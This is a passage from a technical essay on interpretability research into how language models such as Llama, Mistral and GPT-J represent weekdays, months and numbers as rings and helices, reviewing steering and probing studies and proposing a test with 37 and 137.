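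A ring can form in a model that doesn't calculate with it. GPT-2 has rings for both weekdays and months but can't do the arithmetic. It got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, where guessing would give about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

### Putting a different day on the ring

Engels and colleagues then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the ring when they answer such questions. In "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the ring. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, which removed any other copy of "Monday" at that token. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The same method worked for months,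 but less well. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day or month to the final token.

Later layers can therefore identify the day from just two coordinates. This is good evidence that the models use the ring, but it fits the residue and separate-names readings equally well, because the experimenters moved the activation only to the positions of other real days or months.

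They also tried positions that no day occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they swept over a grid of points from the centre of the ring to twice its radius. The angle largely determined which day the model answered. But they recorded only the top-scoring of the seven days at each point, so this experiment couldn't detect an intermediate value.

Their evidence for continuous time comes from a different experiment, in which they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and looked at the weekday's position in layer 30. "Very early" and "morning" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" and "evening" moved it towards the next. Without such phrases, they had found nothing between neighbouring days or months.

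### Seven steps around the weekday ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the continuous reading, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They put each day into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", averaged the activations at the weekday token for each day, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation at layer 2 along this curve in equal steps and recorded the model's output at the end of the sentence. Over a full circuit, the output changed in seven steps, staying nearly constant around each weekday and changing quickly between one weekday and the next.

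They also measured sensitivity, meaning how far the state at layer 28 moves in response to a tiny change at layer 2. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie on plateaus, where a small change has little effect, separated by steep boundaries. Sensitivity around the ring had seven minima, one at each weekday, whereas a continuous ring should have low sensitivity all the way round. The minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

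The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days. This ratio depends heavily on the direction of the push.

| Direction of the push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

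The first row measures the staircase in another way, and it is convincing for Llama and Mistral. But the argument from plateaus requires low sensitivity in every direction, and the contrast on that measure is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of natural activations.

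The model's vocabulary amplifies the seven steps but doesn't fully explain them. Llama has separate tokens for the seven day names, and moving round the ring changes their scores a lot, even in sentences where the model gives all seven together only about 2% of the probability. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and repeated the measurement, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same peaks. Each weekday name's score changed most near its own day. The tokens whose scores rose and fell seven times per circuit had nothing to do with weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' vectors were.

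### Time of day and uncertainty

For the ring to be continuous, some inputs must fall between the days. Time of day is the most obvious candidate, so Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "It was 9pm on Monday." for 22 hours. Llama represents the hour at the weekday token, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. That plane contains only 0.2% of the variation between hours, and the main direction for clock time is at 88 degrees to it.

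Within the plane, they found the same shifts as Engels and colleagues, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, or about three hours if a full day covers about 51 degrees, even though the prompts covered nearly the whole day. The shifts are real, but they are weak evidence that the plane represents the time of day, because phrases about the weather or mood, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

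A steering test makes the clock interpretation even less likely. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers computed the expected hour by adding up the model's probabilities for 625 ways to write a time. They then steered the activation at "Wednesday" by the same distance in each of three directions.

| Direction of steering | Change in the expected hour |
|---|---|
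| Up to halfway along the ring to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |
| A random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |

Moving half a day around the ring changed the expected time by about a minute. The model responds to a representation of the hour at this token, but that representation doesn't lie along the ring.

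Gupta and colleagues tested whether points between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is. They used thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. Each state stayed close to the direction of one of the two named days and moved towards the centre as the wording became more balanced. If uncertainty moved the state round the ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday should have put it near Tuesday. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest named day barely changed. Averaging all the sentences would have hidden this pattern, because the mean of a Monday cluster and a Wednesday cluster lies between them even if no single state does.

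The result is less clear for neighbouring days, whose clusters overlap. The researchers also read these states at the full stop, because the model has to process both days first. In ordinary text, the day is easy to decode at the weekday's own token, but decoding accuracy is close to chance at later tokens, so the full stop may not be where Llama best represents such uncertainty.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

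Constructed prompts might miss what the space between two days represents in ordinary text, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and the other 32,799 to see which parts of it ordinary text reaches.

Ordinary contexts mostly move the whole ring of weekdays without turning it. Activations for the same weekday typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the points seemed to fill the ring. An excerpt could, however, shift the activation in the same direction whichever day it ended with. To remove such shifts, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven distinct clusters.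 Subtracting the average would not have removed a rotation, because a rotation moves Monday and Thursday in different directions.

Some clustering at this token is unsurprising, since there are only seven weekday tokens. The continuous reading requires context to move those tokens around the ring in a way that later layers use. The hour and the stated uncertainty did not do this, nor did 32,799 ordinary contexts.

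Llama's activations can take any position in the plane, but later layers respond to most positions as they would to the nearest day. A digital circuit may be a useful comparison. A voltage can take any value between 0 and 5 volts, but the next component treats values near 0 volts as 0 and values near 5 volts as 1.

### Why steering near the output is smooth

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They also fitted a closed curve to weekday activations in Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved along it, the model's output probability shifted gradually from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, and the same happened for months. They conclude that the shape of the ring constrains the model's behaviour.

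The two experiments change different states. Gupta and colleagues steered the named day at layer 2. Wurgaft and colleagues asked questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and steered the last token at layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct answer, so their curve orders the days the model is about to output, whichever day appears in the question.

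Close to the output, the probabilities of the days would change smoothly even if the days were represented only as seven separate names. Suppose each day has a fixed direction, the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and a day's score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the state. When the state points in Monday's direction, Monday gets about 96% of the probability and each neighbour about 2%. A quarter of the way to Tuesday, the split between Monday and Tuesday is roughly 87% to 13%, and halfway it is even. The change is gradual because the function that turns scores into probabilities is gradual, even though nothing in this example represents a time between Monday and Tuesday.

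Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the other team's questions to find the cause of the disagreement. Steering the named day at layer 2 again produced stepwise changes, and steering the answer at layer 28 again produced smooth ones, so the choice of prompt explains little of the disagreement. On these questions, sensitivity along the ring was 3.56 times higher between the days than at the days themselves, close to the 3.71 for ordinary sentences.

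It is harder to separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the token. Steering the named day produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never from layer 22 onwards. Steering the last token never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. An experimenter can't steer the answer at layer 2, because the model hasn't computed it yet, or the named day at layer 28, because the model no longer uses it. Still, the steps get steeper with more layers between the intervention and the measurement, which suggests that those layers create them.

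Wurgaft and colleagues also have evidence that the ring and the model's answers share a shape. When the model answers without any intervention, it gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours, so the output probabilities form a ring too. Distances along the two rings correlate at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances between activations. The correlations along the rings partly reflect the method, though. For weekdays, the researchers added four interpolated points between every pair of averages, so they were mostly comparing two curves they had drawn themselves.

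They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a gradual change from one day or month to another. The paths they found followed the activation ring much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.75 versus 0.32 for months). This is stronger evidence because the search didn't start from the curve. It shows that near the output, a position between two days corresponds to probability split between two answers, not to a time of day. That is a reasonable reading of the late ring, but it doesn't apply to the early ring.

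### What the theory of representation manifolds requires

Modell and colleagues explain mathematically when a model's activations should form a manifold, which is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. Their main hypothesis is that values and directions in the activation space match one to one, without jumps. If the values form a continuous circle, the activations form a closed loop. If there are only seven separate values, the activations are seven separate points. The theory allows both kinds of weekday ring, so the researcher has to propose which set of values the model uses.

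Their central theorem is that lengths along the loop are proportional to lengths in the concept itself if the similarity between two activations falls in a regular way as nearby values move apart. This gives a testable prediction for a continuous feature but none for seven separate days, because no continuous path connects one day to the next.

They tested the prediction on dates instead of weekdays, using an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors to embed every date from "1st January" to "31st December". Distances along the resulting loop correlated at 0.97 with distances in the calendar year. Real inputs such as 20 January fall between the months, so a continuous yearly cycle is a much more plausible reading here. But the result concerns a different model, and they compared distances without testing what later calculations use.

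### How text statistics alone produce a ring

A ring can also come from nothing more than which words people use together. The proof by Karkada and colleagues that text statistics can turn word embeddings into waves covers the months too. Word embeddings approximately reproduce a table of associations, in which the entry for words i and j is

log(P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))).

P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) · P(j) is how often they would by chance. For the months, each row of the table is roughly the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves.

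A simplified example with four seasons shows why. Each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two patterns, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), reproduce this table exactly, apart from a constant that all four seasons share. Used as coordinates, they put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are four points on a circle. The table contains no angles or calendar, and the points between the seasons have no meaning in this method.

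The ring of months doesn't depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues set every association between two months to zero in data from Wikipedia, and the vectors still formed a ring in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" weren't. In the researchers' model, each word has a time of year when people use it most, and two words are more strongly associated the more their seasons overlap.

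Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar effect in a network trained only to compress and restore lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a chunk of Wikipedia text. When the network compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, the months formed a ring. Related words share directions in such a network, so "December" helps to restore "Christmas" when both are present. If a text mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. When the network could use more numbers, the ring disappeared and each month got its own direction. In a second collection of web text, the days of the week also formed a ring.

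Neither method involves date arithmetic, and the second doesn't even use word order. This makes the ring in GPT-2 less puzzling, but it also means that a ring in a language model is no evidence that the model calculates with cyclic time.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature that can look alike on a plot. One kind marks the presence of something, such as the word "March", and a ring of twelve such features reflects which words occur together. The other kind stores a value, such as the cosine of an angle. The circles in modular-addition networks store values, since every pair of inputs occurs only once in the data and no two numbers appear together more often than any others. The researchers suggest checking whether a ring matches the pattern of co-occurrence, and the ring of months does.

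That check identifies a likely origin, but a ring that started as a by-product of compression can still become useful. Engels and colleagues showed that later layers in two models read the starting day and month from it. December is near January on the ring because people write about winter in connection with both months, so the ring also carries real information about the cycle of the year. Given the statistical account, we don't need to suppose that the model has a continuous clock or adds by rotation.

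For weekdays, the evidence therefore best supports seven separate states whose arrangement comes from how people use the words. The residue reading also allows only seven positions, so finding seven isn't evidence against it. Supporting that reading would require evidence that later layers use one step round the ring to add one day. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number neurons do the addition instead, although other models may differ.

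### Months are still an open case

Several of these results cover only one of the two rings.

| Result | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Ring in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes |
| Moving the named day or month changes the answer | Yes | Yes, but less strongly |
| Smooth steering close to the output | Yes | Yes |
| Shifts from "very early" and "very late" | Yes | Not tested |
| Seven steps, hour steering, uncertainty and ordinary text | Yes | Not tested |
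| Ring in compressed word lists | Yes | Yes |
| Ring survives without co-occurrence within the group | Not tested | Yes |

The evidence against a continuous ring comes only from weekdays, so months could turn out differently. Writers often place events within a month, as in "late January" or "20 January", and Modell and colleagues found that dates fill the yearly loop in a text-embedding model. An obvious next experiment is to repeat the layer-2 test with months. If "late January" moved the representation of the month much further towards February than "rainy January" did, and steering to that point made the model expect a later date, that would be evidence, lacking for weekdays, that the ring of months represents continuous time.

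## Test the readings on numbers outside the fitted or trained range

The number helix in GPT-J comes from fits to the numbers 0 to 99, where size and residue mod 100 coincide. Comparing 37 with 137 can help separate the two. These numbers share a position on all four of the helix's circles, but 137 is larger by 100 and has a third digit. If the period-100 circle represents the residue mod 100, 137 should land at the same point as 37. If that circle is part of a curved size scale, 137 should lie well beyond 99. If the model has a separate code for three-digit numbers, the fit to 0 to 99 should not predict where 137 goes.

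Researchers use several tests with new numbers, and they answer different questions.

| Test | Example | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Number left out of the fit, but inside its range | Fit 0 to 99 without 37 | A regular code from an arbitrary point for each number |
| Number beyond the fitted range that the model knows | Fit 0 to 99, then test 137 | Size, residue mod 100 and a separate three-digit code |
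| Number longer than one token | 482137 | A code for the last token from a code for the whole number |
| Input that never occurred in training | A sum of 20 terms after training on at most 19 | A rule that continues from one that holds only for the trained cases |

### Filling gaps inside the range

For GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line and a period-100 circle to the 90 numbers below 100 that don't end in 3, then projected the ten that do onto the fitted curve. Each landed roughly in its place among its neighbours, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched the other 20% into sums, the helix still restored the right answer better than principal components did.

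Neither test can distinguish size from residue mod 100, because both readings place 37 between 36 and 38. The 80/20 split is more informative about the small circles. If 37 is left out of the fit, about seven of the nine other numbers ending in 7 are still in it, so 37's position on the period-10 circle comes partly from numbers of very different sizes. Its position on the large circle has to come from its neighbours, because no other number below 100 has residue 37 mod 100.

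Leaving out every number that ends in 3 when fitting the period-10 circle would be a sharper test. If the last digits form a ring, 3 should lie at 108 degrees, between 2 and 4. If the digits are ten unrelated symbols, each with its own direction, 3 should land near the centre, because the plane fitted to the other nine contains almost no information about it. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only the period-100 circle when they left out these numbers, so their result doesn't show which of these is true.

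Levy and Geva's digit probes and the sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues also succeeded on unseen numbers, but those numbers came from the same range as the training numbers.

### Crossing 100

GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, including 137. The first principal component of its activations jumps at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this jump to mean that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, and they limited their helix to two-digit numbers. Their paper therefore doesn't show where 137 would fall on the helix.

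The jump counts against a single smooth size scale, on which 99 should be about as close to 100 as to 98. A closed circle of period 100 doesn't predict the jump either, because 100 should follow 99 and land on the same point as 0. But the jump is weaker evidence for a completely separate code for three-digit numbers. About 72% of the numbers from 0 to 360 have three digits, so a single feature marking them could account for much of the variation and dominate the first component while all the circles continue unchanged.

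The Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 also come from the range 0 to 360, where most numbers have three digits. Three-digit numbers must therefore have periodic features too, though perhaps along different directions from those of two-digit numbers. In Llama 3 8B, Fu and colleagues' linear probe for residue mod 10 was almost perfect on the numbers 0 to 999, so a single classifier handled both 37 and 137. This is only partial evidence that the directions are shared, because the probe was trained on numbers of both lengths and could have combined one set of directions for short numbers with another for long ones. Training it only on 100 to 999 and testing it on 0 to 99 would rule this out.

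The waves with periods near 200 in the neurons that write GPT-J's answers could also distinguish 37 from 137, which would be on opposite sides of such a circle. But Kantamneni and Tegmark measured these waves over the 199 possible answers from 0 to 198, where the longest period the transform can measure is 199. Any slow rise or fall across that range would therefore appear as a period near 200. The strongest period in the model's final scores was most often 10.

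The clearest evidence about the hundreds comes from Llama 3.1 8B. When Feucht and colleagues patched states from month questions into ordinary sums, a state that should have given 14 also made 114 more likely, sometimes more likely than 14. Answers 100 above the expected sum also became more likely with weekday and hour questions.

An imprecise size scale would have raised 13 and 15 instead. We'd expect this echo if the patch carries 14's position on the number circles, because all the periods Feucht and colleagues found divide 100. They describe an echo only at a distance of 100, so the patched state must also separate 14 from 34 and 64. They suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds place when it works with months, weekdays and hours, because those sums are always small.

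The echo can't distinguish residue mod 100 from the last two decimal digits, since 14 and 114 agree on both. It also doesn't show that Llama generally confuses 14 with 114, because the model gets 97% of ordinary sums right. The missing hundreds may come from the prompt that receives the patch. If so, 114 should rank above 14 mainly when that prompt's own sum is above 100. Researchers could check this by sorting the existing results by that sum.

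### Numbers that take several tokens

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. They fitted the probes to the last token's activation in a middle layer. In the table, a score of 0 again means chance performance.

| Model | Mod 10 | Mod 100 | Mod 1,000 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
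| Llama 3 8B | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |

They consider this a harder test than probing single tokens because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. But most of these residues don't depend on the whole number. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so 482137 becomes 482 and 137. Since 90% of the numbers up to 999,999 have six digits, the last token usually contains the last three digits, which are enough to determine the residues mod 10, 100 and 1,000. A probe could therefore read these residues even if the model never combined the two groups. The paper also mentions success with residues mod 10,000, which would require a digit from the earlier group, but its table of scores stops at 1,000.

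The GPT-2 result is a little more informative because GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers below 1,000, so it must split some three-digit endings across tokens. Its high score for residue mod 1,000 suggests that it uses digits from an earlier token in at least some of these cases.

Residue mod 7 depends on the whole number, and every model scored near chance on it. But probes can't read this residue from the smaller models or Llama 3 8B even for single tokens, so the failure doesn't show that these models can't combine groups of digits. Residue mod 3 would be a better test for Llama 3 8B, because probes can read it almost perfectly from the model's single-token embeddings. Since 1,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, the model could find the residue of 482137 by adding those of 482 and 137. Both residues are 2, and their sum, 4, leaves a remainder of 1. A probe that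 recovered the residues of such numbers would show that the model had used both groups.

The multi-token scores show that information about the last few digits remains easy to read in the middle layers, but as they stand, they aren't evidence for residues over size or digits. Zhu and colleagues' size probes worked on numbers of up to ten digits in other models, so at least some models also form a rough estimate of the full number.

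### Inputs that a network has never received

The test with 137 cannot be run on the small network trained on addition mod 113, because its embedding matrix has columns only for the numbers 0 to 112.

An experimenter could add a column for 137, but would have to choose its values. Copying the column for 24, the residue of 137 mod 113, would make the network treat 137 as 24, while copying the column for 37 would make it treat 137 as 37. The result would reflect the experimenter's choice, not anything the network learned. The network did get thousands of unseen pairs right, but each number in those pairs had occurred in training.

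A different design allows a real extrapolation test. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) trained networks to add several numbers mod p. The network receives a list of counts rather than the numbers in sequence, so the input for 5 + 5 + 7 has a 2 in the slot for 5 and a 1 in the slot for 7. The list has the same length however many terms there are, so a trained network can accept sums with more terms without new weights.

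Huang and Li compared neurons that use ReLU with neurons that use a sine. Two sine neurons are enough for sums of any length. If the weight for the number n is 2πn/p, the weighted counts add up to 2πS/p, where S is the ordinary total. One neuron outputs sin(2πS/p), and the other uses a shift of a quarter turn to output cos(2πS/p). The output weights can then give each candidate answer c the score

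cos(2π(S − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the residue of S. For p = 113, the sum 100 + 20 + 17 has a total of 137, so the highest score goes to 24.

Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network without biases (constants added to each neuron's input) can't add mod p exactly for two different numbers of terms unless those numbers have the same residue mod p. For example, ten copies of 1 should give 10, and twenty copies should give 20. But doubling the number of copies doubles every count and therefore every score, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

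The sine and ReLU networks were trained on sums with 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 or 19 terms and tested on sums with up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks remained almost perfect far beyond 19 terms. The ReLU networks had trouble even with the trained lengths and fell to chance accuracy on longer sums.

This supports the residue reading for the sine networks, because their output keeps following the remainder as the total grows. But the researchers built the periodic function into the neurons, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn it. The networks in this comparison also had no biases, a condition the proof about ReLU depends on. The ReLU networks' failure isn't evidence against the circles in the mod-113 network, because that network only adds two numbers.

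### Plus and quus

However many new numbers a researcher tests, more than one rule will fit the results. Kripke made this point with a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", defined as follows:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All of the person's earlier answers fit both addition and quus, but under quus the right answer is now 5. The sceptic accepts the mathematics of addition and asks which fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition by "plus". The earlier answers can't be that fact, because they also fit quus.

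Training examples can also fit more than one operation. Fu and colleagues trained some networks on single-token sums with totals of at most 999, which fit ordinary addition, addition mod 1,000 and addition mod 1,111 equally well. With the same optimiser, one run eventually solved unseen sums and another never did.

One serious candidate reading of the number curves is that they represent size up to 99 and follow a different code from 100 onwards. This rule has the same form as quus, and the break in it sounds artificial, but GPT-J's jump at 100 makes it worth testing.

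One reply to Kripke is that people mean plus if they are disposed to give the sum, even for numbers they have never encountered. Kripke objected that human dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. The finite range is less of a problem with networks. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,000 single-token numbers, so researchers can test all one million pairs and find any break from addition like the one at 57 in Kripke's example. A break could still occur among longer numbers that nobody has tested.

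GPT-J gets about a fifth of its sums below 100 wrong. Its answers alone can't tell us whether it adds but makes occasional errors, or perfectly computes a strange function that differs from addition in just those cases. Knowing the mechanism helps more. If GPT-J usually forms the right sum and then makes an error of 10 when reading it out, as Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest, one process explains both its correct answers and many of its errors.

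Another reply is that we should prefer plus to quus because it is the simpler rule. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses but can't explain what makes one of them true of the speaker. Researchers who only want to predict a network's behaviour can still use simplicity as a guide, though what counts as simple depends on the system. Two sine neurons can add any number of terms mod p, whereas a network of ReLU neurons without biases needs more neurons as the number of terms grows. For a tokenizer that works with strings of digits, a break at 100 may be simpler than a smooth size scale.

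Training also favours some rules over others, partly because of their structure. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) studies alternative carry functions, which change what one column of a sum passes to the next. For example, carrying 3 instead of 1 would turn 27 + 35 into 82, but would give the ordinary answer whenever no column reached 10. Networks learned some carry functions much more easily than others, and with a suitable one, even simple networks could generalise far beyond their training examples. We still have to test which rule a particular network has learned.

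A new test number can separate two readings only if they predict different results for it. Testing 137 can distinguish size from residue mod 100, but not parity, residue mod 10 and residue mod 100 from each other, because all three predict that 137 will be represented like 37. It also can't rule out a change at 1,000. Researchers don't need to exclude every possible rule, only those they have reason to suspect, such as a change at 100 or 1,000, where numerals get longer and the tokenizer may split them differently.

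### Kripke's argument as an evaluation

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, conclude from this argument that accuracy on unseen examples doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule. They propose testing separately whether a model can state a rule in general form and whether it can apply a rule repeatedly to its own output. They tested ten openly available models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters.

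The test of whether models can state a rule used 214 pairs of school maths problems, each pair with different stories and numbers but the same solution. The model wrote a formula for one problem and then applied it to the other. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% right when they solved the second problem directly, and 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. The formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4% when the largest quantity had 13 digits. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote a correct formula more than 85% of the time.

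In the test of repeated application, the prompt gave a complete procedure for addition. At each step, the model had to add the last digits and the carry, write down one digit of the result, and remove the last digits of both numbers. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but only 39 of 100 with 35 digits. But a correct answer is poor evidence that a model followed a particular rule. Even at five digits, Qwen3-32B followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 sums it got right. For 55900 + 40560, its steps led to 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460.

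Barman and colleagues also trained models on sums and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained on numbers with up to 20 digits.

| Training method | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Text with added number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Text with markers for each digit's column | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

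The added number features contain a measure of size, along with sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten, so the researchers in effect supplied the model with number circles. Accuracy still collapsed when the numbers were a few digits longer. Circles can therefore give a network useful information about numbers without giving it a procedure that works at every length.

In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe using the same features read the last digit of a sum correctly in 84.8% of cases, but the sum's residue mod 100 in only 9.6%. Both figures come from sums of numbers below 1,000. The model failed on far longer sums, so these figures can't show why it failed.

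Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the numerals and applying the addition procedure. A model could represent residues correctly and still get a carry wrong, so failure on long sums is weak evidence against any particular reading of the number circles. They also switched off Qwen3's step-by-step thinking, and much stronger models now exist, so the scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

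### A test with 37 and 137

To distinguish the readings, an experimenter needs to fit the circles on two-digit numbers and then use them to change the model's representation of a three-digit number. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good choice because it adds accurately and has a single token for every number up to 999.

The experimenter fits the helix to the activations for 0 to 99 and records where 137 lands on it. The experimenter then gives the model the sum 137 + 25, which should give 162, and changes the activation for 137 so that its position on each circle is that of 67, leaving the linear component alone. The positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 stay the same, because 137 and 67 differ by a multiple of 10. The position on the period-100 circle changes, and so should the positions on the period-20 and period-50 circles that Feucht and colleagues found in this model's sums. As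 a control, the experimenter makes the same change to the activation for 37 in 37 + 25.

| Reading | Where 137 lands on the curve fitted to 0–99 | Answer to 37 + 25 after the change | Answer to 137 + 25 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | Beyond 99 | Between 62 and 92 | Between 92 and 162 |
| Residue mod 100, with size stored separately | At 37 on the circles, further along the line | 92 | 192 |
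| Decimal digits | At 37 on the circles, with a new component for the hundreds | 92 | 192 |
| Separate code for three-digit numbers | No predictable place | 92 | 162 |
| Parity or residue mod 10 only | At 37 on the small circles | 62 | 162 |
| Trace of text statistics | Depends on how common 137 is | 62 | 162 |

An unchanged answer of 162 is ambiguous without the control, 37 + 25. If the same change turns the control's answer from 62 into 92, the model uses the large circle for two-digit numbers but not for 137, which supports a separate code. If the control stays at 62, either the model doesn't use the large circle or the intervention was too weak. The experimenter could then replace the whole activation for 37 with the one for 67. If that produced 92, the other information in the activation would matter more than the circles.

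An answer of 192 would still fit both the residue and digit readings, but the rest of the activation can help distinguish them. A size component should rise steadily from 100 to 199, whereas a component for the hundreds digit should stay level over that range and jump at 200. Numbers such as 482037 also help, because the last group, 037, has three digits but the same value as 37. A feature that marks three-digit strings would respond to 037 as it does to 137, while a feature for the hundreds digit would respond as it does to 37.

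The model might also use the same small circles for 37 and 137 but not the same large one. To check, the experimenter can turn the circles for 137 to their positions for 38. If so, the last digit of the answer should change from 2 to 3, even though the turn to 67 had no effect.
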